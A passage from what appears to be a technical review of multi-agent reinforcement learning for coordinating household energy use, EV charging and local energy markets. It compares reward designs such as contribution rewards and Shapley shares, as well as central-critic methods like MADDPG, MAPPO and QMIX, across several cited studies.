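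The last term does not depend on agent *i*'s action, so if *i* changes its action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. The action that gives the best Dᵢ is therefore also best for the group, given what the others do. This doesn't guarantee the best possible outcome, because some improvements require several homes to change together.

The two-period example from the background section shows how a contribution reward differs from a reward based on a home's own bill. Ten homes each use one unit of electricity, all of it in either period A or period B. A unit in period A costs a tenth of the number of homes using that period, and a unit in period B always costs 1. With all ten homes in period A, each pays 1 and the group pays 10. If one home moves to period B, it still pays 1, but the other nine now pay 0.9 each and the group bill falls to 9.1. The move doesn't change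 the home's reward if its agent is trained on its own bill. If the agent is trained on its contribution, with period A as the default, the reward is 0.9, the amount the move saves the group.

| Homes in period B | Bill of each home in B | Bill of each home in A | Group bill | Contribution reward of each home in B | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 10.0 | – | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 5.05 |
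| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | −0.1 | 6.80 |

Agents trained on this reward stop moving when five homes are in period B. The group bill is lowest at that point, but the generation cost has risen by a quarter. The result depends on which cost the developer uses for G. If G measured generation cost instead, the first home to move would receive −0.05, and all ten would stay in period A.

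Rewarding each home with the group total creates the same incentive as rewarding its contribution, but is harder to learn from. Suppose three of the ten homes try period B on the same day and the group bill falls by 2.1. A group reward credits all ten homes with that improvement, including the seven that did nothing. The contribution reward gives 0.5 to each home that moved and nothing to the rest. Credit assignment is the task of working out who caused a shared result.

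As the group grows, it becomes harder for an agent to detect its own effect on the total cost. Suppose 30 homes have daily costs that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of about £3, and one agent's better choice would save 50 pence a day. The combined cost of the other 29 homes has a standard deviation of about £16 a day. Averaging over 40 days reduces this to about £2.50, which is still five times the saving. The contribution reward subtracts the result that the default action would have given on the same day, so most of this variation cancels.

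The match between Dᵢ and G is exact for a single decision, but it can become less exact over a whole day because what a battery does in the morning changes what the default action would cost in the evening. An agent that adds up its contributions period by period could gain a little by getting into a state where the default action would be expensive.

### Learning from an optimiser that knows the whole day

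The training method built on the optimiser works as follows:

1. A data generator, itself trained on real records, produces a day of household demand, car trips and solar output for every home.
2. An optimiser schedules all the homes together, with perfect knowledge of the day's prices, weather and trips.
3. The program splits the solution into separate experiences. For each home and period, it records the price, the action that the optimiser chose and the group's result.
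4. It recalculates the group's result with that one home on its default action and subtracts, which gives Dᵢ.
5. It updates the home's own table of values, which has an entry for each combination of price level and action.
6. After training, each home acts alone. It looks up the current price in its table and takes the action with the highest value.

The update in step 5 is ordinary Q-learning with Dᵢ as the reward:

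Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[Dᵢ + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the price level, a the action, V(s′) the best value available in the next period, α the learning rate and γ the weight on the future. The agent observes only the price, including its carbon charge. Charbonnier found that these tables worked best with a single observation.

Charbonnier compared this method with agents that explored the simulator by themselves, and measured savings against homes that always take the default action. With four homes, exploring agents trained on the group total raised costs by £43.47 per home per month compared with homes with no flexibility. Contribution rewards gave a single exploring agent large savings, but these shrank as more homes joined. Only agents that learned from the optimiser kept their performance in larger groups, and those trained on the contribution reward did best. With 30 homes, they saved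 £44.88 per home per month, or 18.6 per cent of the total cost.

The optimiser's solutions help an agent learn because every home in them already behaves sensibly and consistently. When an agent learns by exploring instead, its neighbours are still changing their policies.

When the group is a single home, the group total is that home's own cost. An agent trained on that total barely beat the default, while one trained on its contribution did well, and other homes cannot explain the difference. Subtracting the default case also removes the costs that the day's weather and prices would have caused anyway, which matters a great deal when an agent trains for only 20 rounds of two days each. Part of the contribution reward's advantage therefore comes from better use of scarce data, and the independent learners might have caught up with longer training.

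Charbonnier also tried a substitute that needs no extra simulation, the advantage reward. It is the difference between the learned values of the chosen action and the default action, so it is only as accurate as those values. The advantage reward did worse than the contribution reward.

### Learning an estimate of each home's effect

The contribution reward is expensive to compute. Thirty homes need 30 extra calculations in every period, one for each home's default, and each calculation has to cover the whole group. The optimiser's work also grows quickly with the number of homes. Charbonnier and colleagues avoid both costs by training a central critic in parts:

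1. Each home's policy network reads the prices for the next 24 hours and chooses settings for the battery, heating and appliances for the whole day.
2. The simulator converts the settings into amounts that each home can actually use, and calculates the group's result.
3. A small critic network for each home estimates the value of that home's actions, and another network combines these estimates into one for the group.
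4. Training adjusts the critics until the combined estimate matches the group's results.
5. The program works backwards through the critics to find how a small change in each home's action would change the group estimate, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves it.
6. The homes keep only their policy networks when training ends.

Like the contribution reward, Step 5 gives each policy a measure of how its own action affects the group, but it calculates that measure from a learned slope instead of a second simulation.

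The table gives the thesis's results for 30 homes. The central benchmark is the optimiser that has the whole day's data in advance, so part of the remaining gap comes from uncertainty that no real controller could avoid.

| Training method | Saving per home per month | Reduction in total cost | Share of the benchmark's saving | Growth of training time with the number of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
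| Optimiser's solutions and contribution rewards | £44.88 | 18.6% | 56.4% | Roughly quadratic |
| Critic in parts | £42.42 | 20.0% | 57.3% | Roughly linear |

The two methods perform about equally well, and which one ranks higher depends on the column of results. With 30 homes, the critic trained 34 times faster. One training run with the optimiser took 41 minutes on a desktop processor, so the critic needed a little over a minute. Charbonnier's fitted curves imply that the gap widens in larger groups, to about five hours for the optimiser and three minutes for the critic with 100 homes. With fewer than four homes, however, the critic did worse than no flexibility, and Charbonnier recommends the optimiser's solutions for groups that small. Training the critic on the optimiser's solutions as well brought no further improvement.

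The 2023 preprint of *Centralised rehearsal of decentralised cooperation* reports a speed gain of 38.9 times and a saving of £49.84, or 7.4 per cent, while the 2024 journal version and the thesis both report a speed gain of 34 times. The preprint and the thesis report similar savings in pounds, so their percentages must be based on very different baseline costs, about £670 per home per month in the preprint and £210 in the thesis. The thesis figure looks much more like a household's winter energy cost.

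### How much of the saving needed cooperation

Each home saved £42.42 per month, of which £40.08 came from its own lower energy bill and reduced battery wear. An agent trained only to reduce its own home's costs would have been rewarded for nearly all of these savings. Charbonnier did not test such agents in a group, so the experiments do not measure how much the shared objective added.

The exploring agents thus did poorly mostly because they failed to learn well. When the price is fixed and losses are small, homes that each minimise their own cost should come close to the group's optimum. In the ten-home example, however, at least nine homes would end up in period A even if each learned perfectly to minimise its own bill. Contribution rewards can help with both problems, but the Oxford results are evidence only about the failure to learn.

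The fixed price also limits what the tests of larger groups can show. Charbonnier copied trained policies to additional homes and found that they still saved money. But a policy that sends every car to the same cheap hour would also pass this test, because that hour stays cheap in this simulator, unlike in the one with 1,200 Belgian homes. Charbonnier also reports that coordination leaves the bills of non-participating homes unchanged, which follows directly from the fixed price.

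Some of the experiments also simulate how the local network responds. On a model of a 55-home European network, the trained agents unexpectedly caused fewer voltage violations than either the optimiser or homes with no flexibility, although neither the agents' reward nor the optimiser's objective included voltage. The optimiser caused many more violations than the inflexible homes because it charged and discharged heavily to exploit price differences, while the trained agents spread their charging more evenly. The benefit came from heating and appliances. When Charbonnier tested cars alone, coordination increased the violations.

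### Dividing the reward by Shapley value

Contribution rewards do not add up to the group's gain. With five homes in period B, the group saves 2.5, but the five contribution rewards of 0.1 total only 0.5. The mismatch does no harm in training, where the reward is just a number, but it becomes a problem if someone wants to pay the agents out of what the group saved.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the whole gain among the agents. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join. The first home to join would add 0.9, and the next four would add 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Each home is equally likely to hold any place in the order, so each receives 0.5, and the shares add up to 2.5.

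Used as a training reward, however, the Shapley value can encourage homes to raise the group's cost. If a sixth home moves to period B, the group's saving drops to 2.4, but the newcomer receives a share of 0.4, and it would get nothing by staying. Homes would keep moving until nine were in period B and the group bill was back at 9.1. Part of each newcomer's share comes from the homes that moved before it, so dividing the saving fairly recreates the conflict that the contribution reward removes.

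Fraija, Henao and colleagues used Shapley values to train three aggregators, companies that manage the demand of groups of homes, in *Cooperative price-based demand response program for multiple aggregators* (2024). Each aggregator offered discounts to three or four simulated houses modelled on real ones in Quebec, and the simulated houses then rescheduled their electric heating. The network operator paid the aggregators a shared reward that grew as total demand became flatter. Each aggregator also counted its own revenue from selling electricity.

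The trained aggregators cut the ratio of peak to average demand from 1.9 to 1.61. Training took 29 per cent fewer episodes than when the operator gave each aggregator a third of the group's total reward, and the final reward was more than 5 per cent higher. This is further evidence that individual credit speeds up learning. Fraija and colleagues leave tests on unfamiliar days to future work, and they measure peaks but not the group bill or the generation cost.

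Their shares also do not depend directly on who lowered the peak. They value a set of aggregators by the squared size of its combined change in demand. If dₙ is aggregator *n*'s change in each period and D is the total change, the Shapley formula then simplifies to

share of *n* = (dₙ · D)/(D · D),

where the dot means multiplying period by period and adding up. An aggregator earns a larger share by moving demand further in the direction that the whole group moved, whether or not its own part of the change helped the peak.

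Shapley values are easy to calculate for three agents, which can form only eight groups, counting the empty one. Thirty homes can form more than a billion groups, so a developer would have to use a shortcut such as this formula or estimate the values from random samples.

### When individual rewards work better

Sharing a reward does not always help even when the agents have a common goal. Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, trained several algorithms to control batteries in CityLearn, a simulated district of buildings, once with individual rewards and once with a joint reward. MAA2C, an algorithm with a central critic, achieved the best overall result using individual rewards, beating the other algorithms on peak demand and on how abruptly the district's demand changed. MAPPO, which also has a central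 critic, did better with the joint reward.

In a separate food-gathering game, the results were reversed, with MAPPO doing better on individual rewards and MAA2C doing worse. Atrazhev links both effects to the greater variance of individual rewards, which helped some algorithms find better policies and made others worse. The better reward therefore depends on the task as well as the algorithm. In CityLearn, the electricity price followed a fixed timetable, so the individual and joint goals probably conflicted little. The experiment did not include contribution rewards.

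### A pilot in eight apartments

All of these results come from simulators. *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination* (Gokhale, Tiben and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in real homes. Researchers at Ghent University controlled the heating of eight apartments for four weeks in February 2023. They wanted the apartments' combined power use to follow a target, a service that a grid operator might buy.

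For each apartment, the system trained a neural network on the previous 30 days of data to predict how much energy the heating would use over the rest of the day, and retrained it every morning. This did not require a model of the buildings. The network estimated how much extra energy the apartment would use if its heating departed from normal operation now. When meeting the target required more power, a central controller switched on the apartments with the lowest extra use first, adjusting its choice every minute and keeping rooms within 1 °C of the temperature their occupants had set.

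In one test with two homes, the target rose at about three in the afternoon. The controller ranked one home first because it usually turned its heating up around five and would soon need the heat anyway. Like a contribution reward, the estimate compares an action with a default. But it measures the effect on one home's energy use, not on the group's result, and a central controller made the decisions.

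Over ten days with two 40-minute targets a day, the apartments' median power use followed the general shape of the target but fell short of it, especially in the second peak. Gokhale and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of homes. They consider the learned ranking better than a random one because its rankings make sense, but they did not compare the two in a trial. The pilot shows that such a system can run in occupied homes, but it did not measure bills or generation cost.

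### A household's reason to leave

Training can make an agent serve the group, but its owner still decides whether to keep using it. When five of the ten homes are in period B, they pay 1 each, the same as before anyone cooperated, while those in period A pay 0.5 each. A home in period B could lower its cost to 0.6 by switching to a selfish agent, which would move it to period A.

Side payments would only partly help. If every home in period A paid 0.25 to one in period B, all ten would end up paying 0.75, less than the 1 they started with. But a home that left the scheme and moved to period A would pay only 0.6, as long as the others continued. Keeping it in the scheme requires a contract or some benefit that it would lose by leaving.

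The problem hardly arose in Charbonnier's main experiments. All 30 homes saved money, and their average savings differed by at most £2.90 a month. But the homes had the same equipment and faced a price that no one could change, so none had to give anything up for the others.

In a further experiment, the shared cost of the 55-home network included a penalty for voltage violations, and the agents could see the lowest voltage on the network. The average saving on a home's own costs dropped to £19.81 a month, about half the saving without the penalty. Charbonnier concludes that households may need compensation for helping the network.

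The breakdown by training run suggests that the problem is failed training. In eight of the ten runs, homes saved an average of £39.07, almost as much as without the penalty, and violations fell by 47.7 per cent. Training failed in the other two, where homes lost an average of £57.22 a month and violations more than doubled. When training worked, households gave up very little money to help the network, so testing policies before installing them would protect households more than compensation would. Charbonnier also recommends such tests, along with insurance to spread any losses.

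*An Exchange Mechanism to Coordinate Flexibility in Residential Energy Cooperatives* (Chakraborty, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2018) proposes a local exchange designed to make participation worthwhile for homes with solar panels and batteries, which use it to trade surplus power. Each home receives or pays an adjustment based on its contribution to the group's battery losses, and the adjustments add up to zero. The exchange then looks for a local price at which every home does better than it would by using its battery independently or not using it at all.

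That condition is easier to meet in the model than in many real markets, because the model's homes earn nothing for sending surplus power to the grid, so any sale to a neighbour creates a gain to share. The condition also compares staying with a baseline in which no one trades. A household deciding whether to leave would instead compare staying with what it could get while its neighbours kept cooperating, and in the ten-home example, leaving is the more attractive option.

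## Electric-vehicle charging with and without shared training information

The faster of the two Oxford methods changed independent learning in two ways, by training the homes' agents on the group's cost and by using critics that combined information about every home. Developers of car-charging agents often make only the second change. Their agents share information during training, but each agent's reward is still based on its own bill. Sharing information can make learning steadier, but it doesn't train agents to reduce the costs their charging adds for other drivers.

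### Learning while everyone else is learning

Independent learners train alongside other agents that are also changing. If one learns to charge at 2 a.m. because electricity is cheap then, that hour becomes expensive once the others learn to do the same. The first agent's environment is therefore non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation has different results as training goes on.

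*Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) produced this effect with 20 simulated cars behind one transformer. The electricity price fell when solar output rose and was unaffected by the cars' charging. The transformer could serve only a limited number of cars at once, and the simulator disconnected the excess at random. Each agent earned rewards only for charging its own car cheaply. Ten cars used PPO, and the other ten used linear Thompson sampling, a simpler method that estimates the reward from each time slot and assumes it does not change.

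When the transformer could serve 30 per cent of the cars, the simpler agents quickly found a good schedule. Their rewards then declined because the PPO agents learned to work around the slots that the simpler agents favoured. Their rewards did not decline in this way at 70 per cent capacity, where cars rarely interfered with each other.

When all 20 cars used the same method, independent agents trained with PPO or two related algorithms earned slightly more than the simpler agents at low transformer capacity and left fewer cars undercharged, though they needed about 500 simulated days to outperform them. A rule that always picked the cheapest slots did worst at low capacity, although it is optimal when the transformer can serve every car and prices are known. The independent agents had therefore learned to spread out their charging instead of crowding into the cheapest slots. Rate and colleagues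 did not compute a central benchmark for the congested cases, so we don't know how much better a central planner would have done.

Non-stationarity also makes stored experience outdated. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a record of past situations, actions and results that they reuse many times. An early record of charging at 2 a.m. shows the result when the other cars were charging at different hours.

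### A central critic for each agent

The best-known remedy comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Their algorithm, MADDPG, relies on a simple observation. If s is the current situation, aᵢ the action of agent *i* and πᵢ its policy, then the probability of the next situation s′ satisfies

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N).

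Once we know how much every car is charging, the policies that led to those choices add nothing. An old record is still useful if it includes everyone's actions. Training works as follows:

1. Each agent acts on its own observations, with some random variation. The replay buffer stores the observations, actions and rewards of all agents.
2. Each agent has its own critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains everyone's observations. The critic estimates agent *i*'s future reward, and training moves the estimate towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). Here rᵢ is the agent's reward, γ is the weight on the future, and the primes mark the next step.
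3. The program calculates how Qᵢ would change if agent *i* changed its action slightly while the others kept theirs. It then adjusts the agent's policy in the direction that raises Qᵢ.
4. After training, the developer discards the critics, and each agent acts on its own observations.

The reward in step 2 belongs to agent *i* alone. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents can therefore have conflicting rewards. *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2023) uses MADDPG to simulate rival electricity sellers, each with a critic that predicts that seller's profit. The sellers still compete, even though they share all their information during training.

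A central critic may even make agents more strategic. Because it takes in everyone's actions, it can separate an agent's own effect on the price from the others' effects. An accurate critic trained on one buyer's bill would lead that buyer to respond to p + qᵢp′ instead of p, which means withholding if the buyer owns a large battery fleet. The critic would still leave out (Q − qᵢ)p′, the rise in everyone else's bills.

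### The same information with two objectives

Suppose seven of the ten homes choosing between periods A and B are in period A, two are in period B, and the tenth is about to choose. A central critic knows all of this. The table gives the result of each choice.

| Choice of the tenth home | Its own bill | Group bill | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period A | 0.8 | 8.4 | 5.20 |
| Period B | 1.0 | 7.9 | 5.45 |

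A perfect critic favours period A if it is trained on the home's own bill or on generation cost, and period B if it is trained on the group bill. Better information makes the critic's estimates more accurate, but the agent tries to lower a different cost only if its reward changes.

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Control* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Talata and Hashemi, 2024) proves a related result for cars that share a transformer. It compares MADDPG's central critics with independent critics, which use only their own car's observations and action. Once both have converged, an independent critic's estimate equals the average of the central critic's estimates over everything the other cars might observe and do, so the two methods change the policies in the same direction on average.

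The central critic's individual updates vary more than an independent critic's, because each depends on what the other cars did in the recorded case. Its advantage comes before the critics have converged, when an independent critic is averaging over behaviour that the other cars may no longer follow.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues then simulated groups of 3, 5, 10 and 20 cars. The price responded to the cars' total load L through the formula

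aL² + bL + c.

Each agent was penalized for its own charging cost and for an undercharged battery. On average, central critics lowered charging costs by about 9.1 per cent compared with independent learning. In the ten-car test, they also reduced the step-to-step variation in charging power by at least 36 per cent. With independent learning, the worst-performing car fell further behind the best as the group grew.

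This is the clearest evidence in these charging studies that shared information can lower bills when the price responds to demand. It does not show that the agents learned to serve the group, because in this simulation the selfish choice and the best choice for the group were nearly the same. The cars made up all the demand, and the price formula was the same in every hour. If all the cars are plugged in for the same hours, spreading the charging evenly gives the lowest group bill. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because a car that moves some of its charging to another hour raises the price there and pays more. Apart from the penalties for an undercharged battery, a planner and a group of well-trained selfish agents would choose the same total load in each hour. The smoother charging probably means the agents learned that shared solution better.

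The comparison has other weaknesses. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues did not compute the central benchmark, although they note that standard optimisation methods could solve the problem. The two methods used different learning rates and slightly different networks. Their average rewards ended at similar levels, so the saving in charging cost was either small compared with the other parts of the reward or offset by them. The paper describes one critic per car in some places and a common critic in others. A common critic fitted to pooled rewards could make training account for the group's costs, which would make the difference the experiment is testing less clear.

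### One value for the whole situation

A developer who wants agents to pursue a common goal doesn't need a separate critic for each. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual practice as one critic for a shared reward, and possibly one per agent when rewards differ. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, typically uses a shared estimate V(s) of how well things will go from the current situation. After the agents act, the program calculates

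r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is positive if the result was better than expected. It then makes the actions just taken more likely, or less likely if the result was worse. PPO limits how far each update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20 per cent. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), developers no longer use MADDPG widely, because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better.

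If the reward r is the group's result, every agent gets the same signal, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Rewards based on each agent's contribution avoid this credit-assignment problem. If r is each agent's own result, the shared estimate again gives agents information without changing what they maximise. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026), a study of agents that set retail prices, trains a central critic while each agent maximises its own reward.

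### A network that mixes individual values

QMIX, another common method, uses a group reward. Each agent's network assigns a value to each action the agent can take. A mixing network then combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate, Q_tot, and training fits Q_tot to the group's results. The mixing network's weights depend on the state of the whole system, such as the queues at every charging station. After training, the developer discards the mixing network, and each agent picks the action with the highest value from its own network.

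For these separate choices to add up to the best joint choice, the mixing network has to satisfy a monotonicity condition for every agent:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0.

This means raising one agent's value can never lower the group's value, Q_tot. An agent that picks the action with its own highest value therefore also picks the action that maximises Q_tot, without knowing what the others will do.

The condition causes a problem when agents can crowd into the same cheap hour. In the two-period example with only two homes, each using all its electricity in one period, the group bill is 2 if both choose the same period, whether A or B, and 1.5 if they choose different periods.

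If the first home's value for A is at least as high as its value for B, monotonicity requires Q_tot to rate both homes in A at least as highly as the first in B and the second in A, although splitting the homes is cheaper. If the first home's value for B is higher, Q_tot must rate both homes in B at least as highly as the first in A and the second in B, which is also wrong because splitting them is cheaper.

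QMIX can still find the best arrangement by giving one home a higher value for A and the other a higher value for B. But its estimates for some other combinations will be wrong, and two homes with the same network and identical observations will always choose the same period. QMIX therefore has trouble representing cases where one car should avoid an hour because another is using it.

### Charging stations that accept or reject cars

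*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) compared QMIX with independent Q-learning at six charging stations in a simulated city. Two stations were fast, two medium and two slow, and each could hold three cars. Between 100 and 250 cars an hour passed through the network. Whenever a driver asked to charge, each station's agent accepted or rejected the request.

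The simulation has no electricity price, so the agents affect one another through queues and traffic. Both methods used a shared reward. All active agents gained 1 point when a car began charging and lost 0.1 for a rejection. The simulator deducted more for failed or late arrivals and made smaller adjustments for queues, distance and urgency.

Over five training runs, agents trained with QMIX accepted 94.0 per cent of requests, compared with 72.4 per cent for independent Q-learning. The average reward per decision was 0.776 with QMIX and 0.578 with independent Q-learning, and QMIX did better in every run. These averages cover all 200 training episodes, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good they became. QMIX was close to its final performance within the first 25 episodes.

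Moumni and colleagues removed parts of the two systems in turn to find the source of the gain. One part was a bonus for accepting cars at less busy stations, and another let independent agents learn from one another's experience.

| Method | Bonus | Shared experience | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Yes | No | 0.759 |
| QMIX | No | No | 0.809 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0.517 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0.561 |
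| Independent | No | No | 0.584 |

Both additions appeared to make results slightly worse. With the same bonus and no shared experience, QMIX scored 0.198 higher than independent learning. Moumni and colleagues attribute this gain to central training, but they acknowledge that the test does not isolate its effect, because each result comes from a single run of 50 episodes.

QMIX also used neural networks with shared weights, while each independent agent used a table with 1,152 separate situations. A neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and shared weights let all six stations learn from the same data. Independent agents with neural networks would have been a fairer comparison.

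The study did not compare either method with a central optimum or a simple rule. Under both methods, every car that a station accepted was charged, so the independent agents lost most of their reward by turning cars away. A rule that accepted any car whenever there was room might have done nearly as well as QMIX. Because both methods used a shared reward, the result also doesn't show the value of sharing one.

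### Stations that trade for a joint profit

In *Profit Maximization for Electric Vehicle Charging Stations Using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Chiu and Tsai (2025) simulated three stations with solar panels and 200 kWh batteries. Each hour, a station's agent decided how much of the drivers' demand to serve and how much to charge or discharge its battery. It had to serve urgent demand immediately but could postpone the rest by an hour.

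The shared reward was the three stations' total profit. Prices came from market records for the US East and West Coasts, so they did not change with the stations' demand. Drivers paid 120 per cent of the wholesale price. A station could sell surplus energy to another station at 90 per cent of the wholesale price or to the grid at 80 per cent, so each kWh traded between stations saved the group 20 per cent of the wholesale price.

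The benchmark is an optimiser with perfect knowledge of future demand, solar output and prices. The table gives the average monthly profit in dollars over the last ten months of training.

| Method | East Coast | West Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with perfect foresight | 35,931 | 29,348 |
| QMIX with two mixing networks | 33,063 | 27,377 |
| QMIX | 31,392 | 24,298 |
| Single-agent Q-learning | 25,788 | 14,707 |
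| MAPPO | 5,980 | 5,718 |
| MADDPG | −17,582 | −1,227 |
| Independent actor-critic | −174,814 | −181,534 |

The best method reached 92 and 93 per cent of the benchmark. It used two mixing networks and trained on the lower of their estimates to reduce overestimation. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often one with a large upward error.

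MAPPO made a profit but earned less than a fifth of what was possible, and MADDPG lost money. Selfish incentives can't explain these losses, because the agents had a common reward. A station that left its battery idle and bought only what its drivers needed would earn at least 20 per cent of the wholesale price on every kWh it sold, as long as that price was positive. MADDPG and the independent actor-critic did worse than this simple rule, so their training had failed.

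The type of algorithm mattered more than whether it used central information. Single-agent Q-learning beat both MAPPO and MADDPG, which use central critics. The three worst performers were all actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy alongside the value estimate. Among those three, the two with central critics lost far less than the third or made a profit. Jiang, Chiu and Tsai suggest that actor-critic methods do poorly because the actions available to a station change with its battery's charge. MADDPG was also a poor fit because Lowe and colleagues designed it for continuous actions, while these stations chose from a fixed list.

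Tuning may explain part of the ranking. Jiang, Chiu and Tsai chose their settings by trial and error and did not formally test how sensitive the results were to those settings. They also trained no agents on individual stations' profits, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared reward helped. Prices were fixed, so it also can't show how any of these methods would handle the price effect.

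### Twenty chargers behind one connection

*Agent-Based Decentralized Energy Management of EV Charging Station with Solar Photovoltaics* (Fan, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies MADDPG to a single solar-powered station with 20 chargers, where cars can also sell energy back to the grid. The station buys electricity on a fixed time-of-use tariff and sells it at recorded wholesale prices, so its total demand does not affect either price.

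The reward was mostly individual. Each charger's agent paid for its own car's energy and battery wear, received an equal share of the income from surplus solar power, and incurred a penalty if the station exceeded the capacity of its grid connection. This penalty made each agent's reward depend on how much the others charged, although the price of energy did not depend on it.

Over a month, plain MADDPG had 19 per cent lower energy costs than the main comparison, a central controller that used Q-learning. But it left about seven times as much charging demand unmet, so some of its apparent saving came from delivering less electricity. Adding a network with a memory of recent prices and solar output reduced MADDPG's unmet demand by 40 per cent. Adding an early warning as well, which penalised an agent for charging too slowly to finish on time, brought the total reduction to 95 per cent. With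 both additions, energy costs were also 7 per cent lower than with plain MADDPG.

Because all three versions of MADDPG had central critics, these improvements came from the memory and the reward. Fan and colleagues did not test independent learners or compute the optimum, so the contribution of the central critics is unknown.

The experiment shows a practical benefit of letting agents act alone after training. The researchers replaced the data from two unreliable chargers with random values. The central controller's decisions for the working chargers became unstable, while the MADDPG agents kept working normally because they used only their own chargers' information.

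### One policy for hundreds of cars

The number of inputs to a central critic grows with the number of agents. In the model by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues, each car contributes five observations and one action, so a critic needs 120 inputs for 20 cars and 4,200 for 700 cars. If every car has its own critic, the total number of inputs grows with the square of the number of cars, from 2,400 to almost 3 million. Rate and colleagues chose independent learning for this reason, although they tested at most 20 cars. QMIX's mixing network also grows with the number of agents.

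Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage TSO-DSO Services Provision Framework for Electric Vehicle Coordination*, gave all cars the same policy network and value network instead of using a central critic. Each car still acted on its own observations and earned its own reward. The cars bought and sold energy, helped control the local voltage, and offered to supply power quickly if a large generator failed. The simulator recalculated local energy prices every 15 minutes from a model of the power network that included the cars' load, so these prices responded to the fleet.

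With 120 cars, the shared policy earned 31.8 per cent more over a test month than separately trained PPO agents, and 24.6 per cent more than a distributed optimisation method in which groups of cars exchange plans until they agree. That method took about seven minutes per decision, while the trained agents took less than a second. Neither comparison includes a central planner given future data in advance, so the gap between the shared policy and such a planner is unknown.

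Each car's part of the update depends only on its own reward and leaves out how its charging affects the other cars, although Wang and colleagues describe training as maximising a sum over all cars. The gain therefore came from basing every update on the pooled experience of 120 cars instead of the experience of one.

With 120 cars, about three quarters of the income also came from the emergency service, which had little to do with the price effect because the grid operator had set its price the day before. This may help explain why one policy worked well here, while the Belgian homes that shared a network left their batteries nearly empty. In a larger test network, revenue per car fell from £7.92 with 500 cars to £7.20 with 700. Wang and colleagues suggest that limits on the network and the stations caused the drop. Falling prices caused by the cars themselves could also have contributed,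 but the study does not separate the two effects.

### Whose data the training needs

Pooling experience requires communication. In Wang and colleagues' study, 120 cars would normally have sent 1.2 million updates over 10,000 rounds of training. The cars skipped updates that would have changed the policy very little, which reduced the total to about 540,000, and they reached the same reward.

A central critic needs more detailed information, because it takes in what each agent observed and did. In a simulator, this information is readily available. Wolgast and Nieße argue that using it raises no privacy problem when the aim is to predict how rival sellers might behave, since no real company has to hand over its data. Training on real households does raise a privacy problem. The critic in the study by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues uses each car's battery level, arrival time and departure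 time, which reveal when people are away from home. Discarding the critic after training protects later data, but the training data has already been collected, and retraining for a new tariff or fleet would require more.

Training in a simulator avoids this problem, but a policy trained among simulated neighbours may do badly among real ones that use different software, as the simpler agents did when they shared a transformer with PPO agents. Lowe and colleagues propose training several policies for each agent and choosing one at random for each episode, so that no agent can rely on its neighbours behaving in one particular way. None of the charging studies described here tested this method.

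## Local energy markets without central training

In a local energy market, neighbours sell surplus electricity to one another before they trade with the outside grid. The members may be homes, shops and factories with different owners and software, and some compete. Many would not want to give their data to a common trainer, so researchers have looked for other ways to make separately trained agents account for one another. An operator can publish better information about the whole market or change what members pay.

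### The case against central training

*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) raises three objections to training agents with a central critic. The critic needs every agent's battery level, consumption, costs and preferences, which competing firms have good reason to keep private. It also has a fixed number of inputs, so a developer has to redesign and retrain it whenever a member joins or leaves. If a rival refuses to take part, the critic has no data on how that rival behaves.

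### Public indicators in place of a critic

Salazar-Peña and colleagues propose that every agent learn separately while observing public measures of the market's condition. They compare this to how ants coordinate through scent trails, without communicating directly. They tested the approach in a simulator that Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera introduced in *MARLEM* (2026).

The simulated market has eight members on a standard 34-node test network: a small factory, a hospital, a university campus, a shopping mall, two residential buildings, a solar farm and a car park. Each has a battery and a capacity of 75 to 180 kilowatts, so a single member can affect the local price. In each of a day's 24 hours, every agent names a price and a quantity. Matched members trade at the midpoint between the buyer's price and the seller's. The grid operator then buys any surplus and sells electricity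 to cover any shortage, always paying less than it charges.

Each agent receives its own battery level, its profit and its forecasts, which can be wrong by up to 30 per cent. It also receives recent prices and ten public indicators, including the imbalance between supply and demand, power line congestion, price volatility and the share of available flexibility in use.

To calculate that last indicator, the operator has to know how much each battery could still charge or discharge. The scheme therefore hides each member's battery data from other members but not from the operator.

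### Trained separately, but not selfish

The agents' reward has the form

base reward × (1 + system factor × contribution factor) − penalties.

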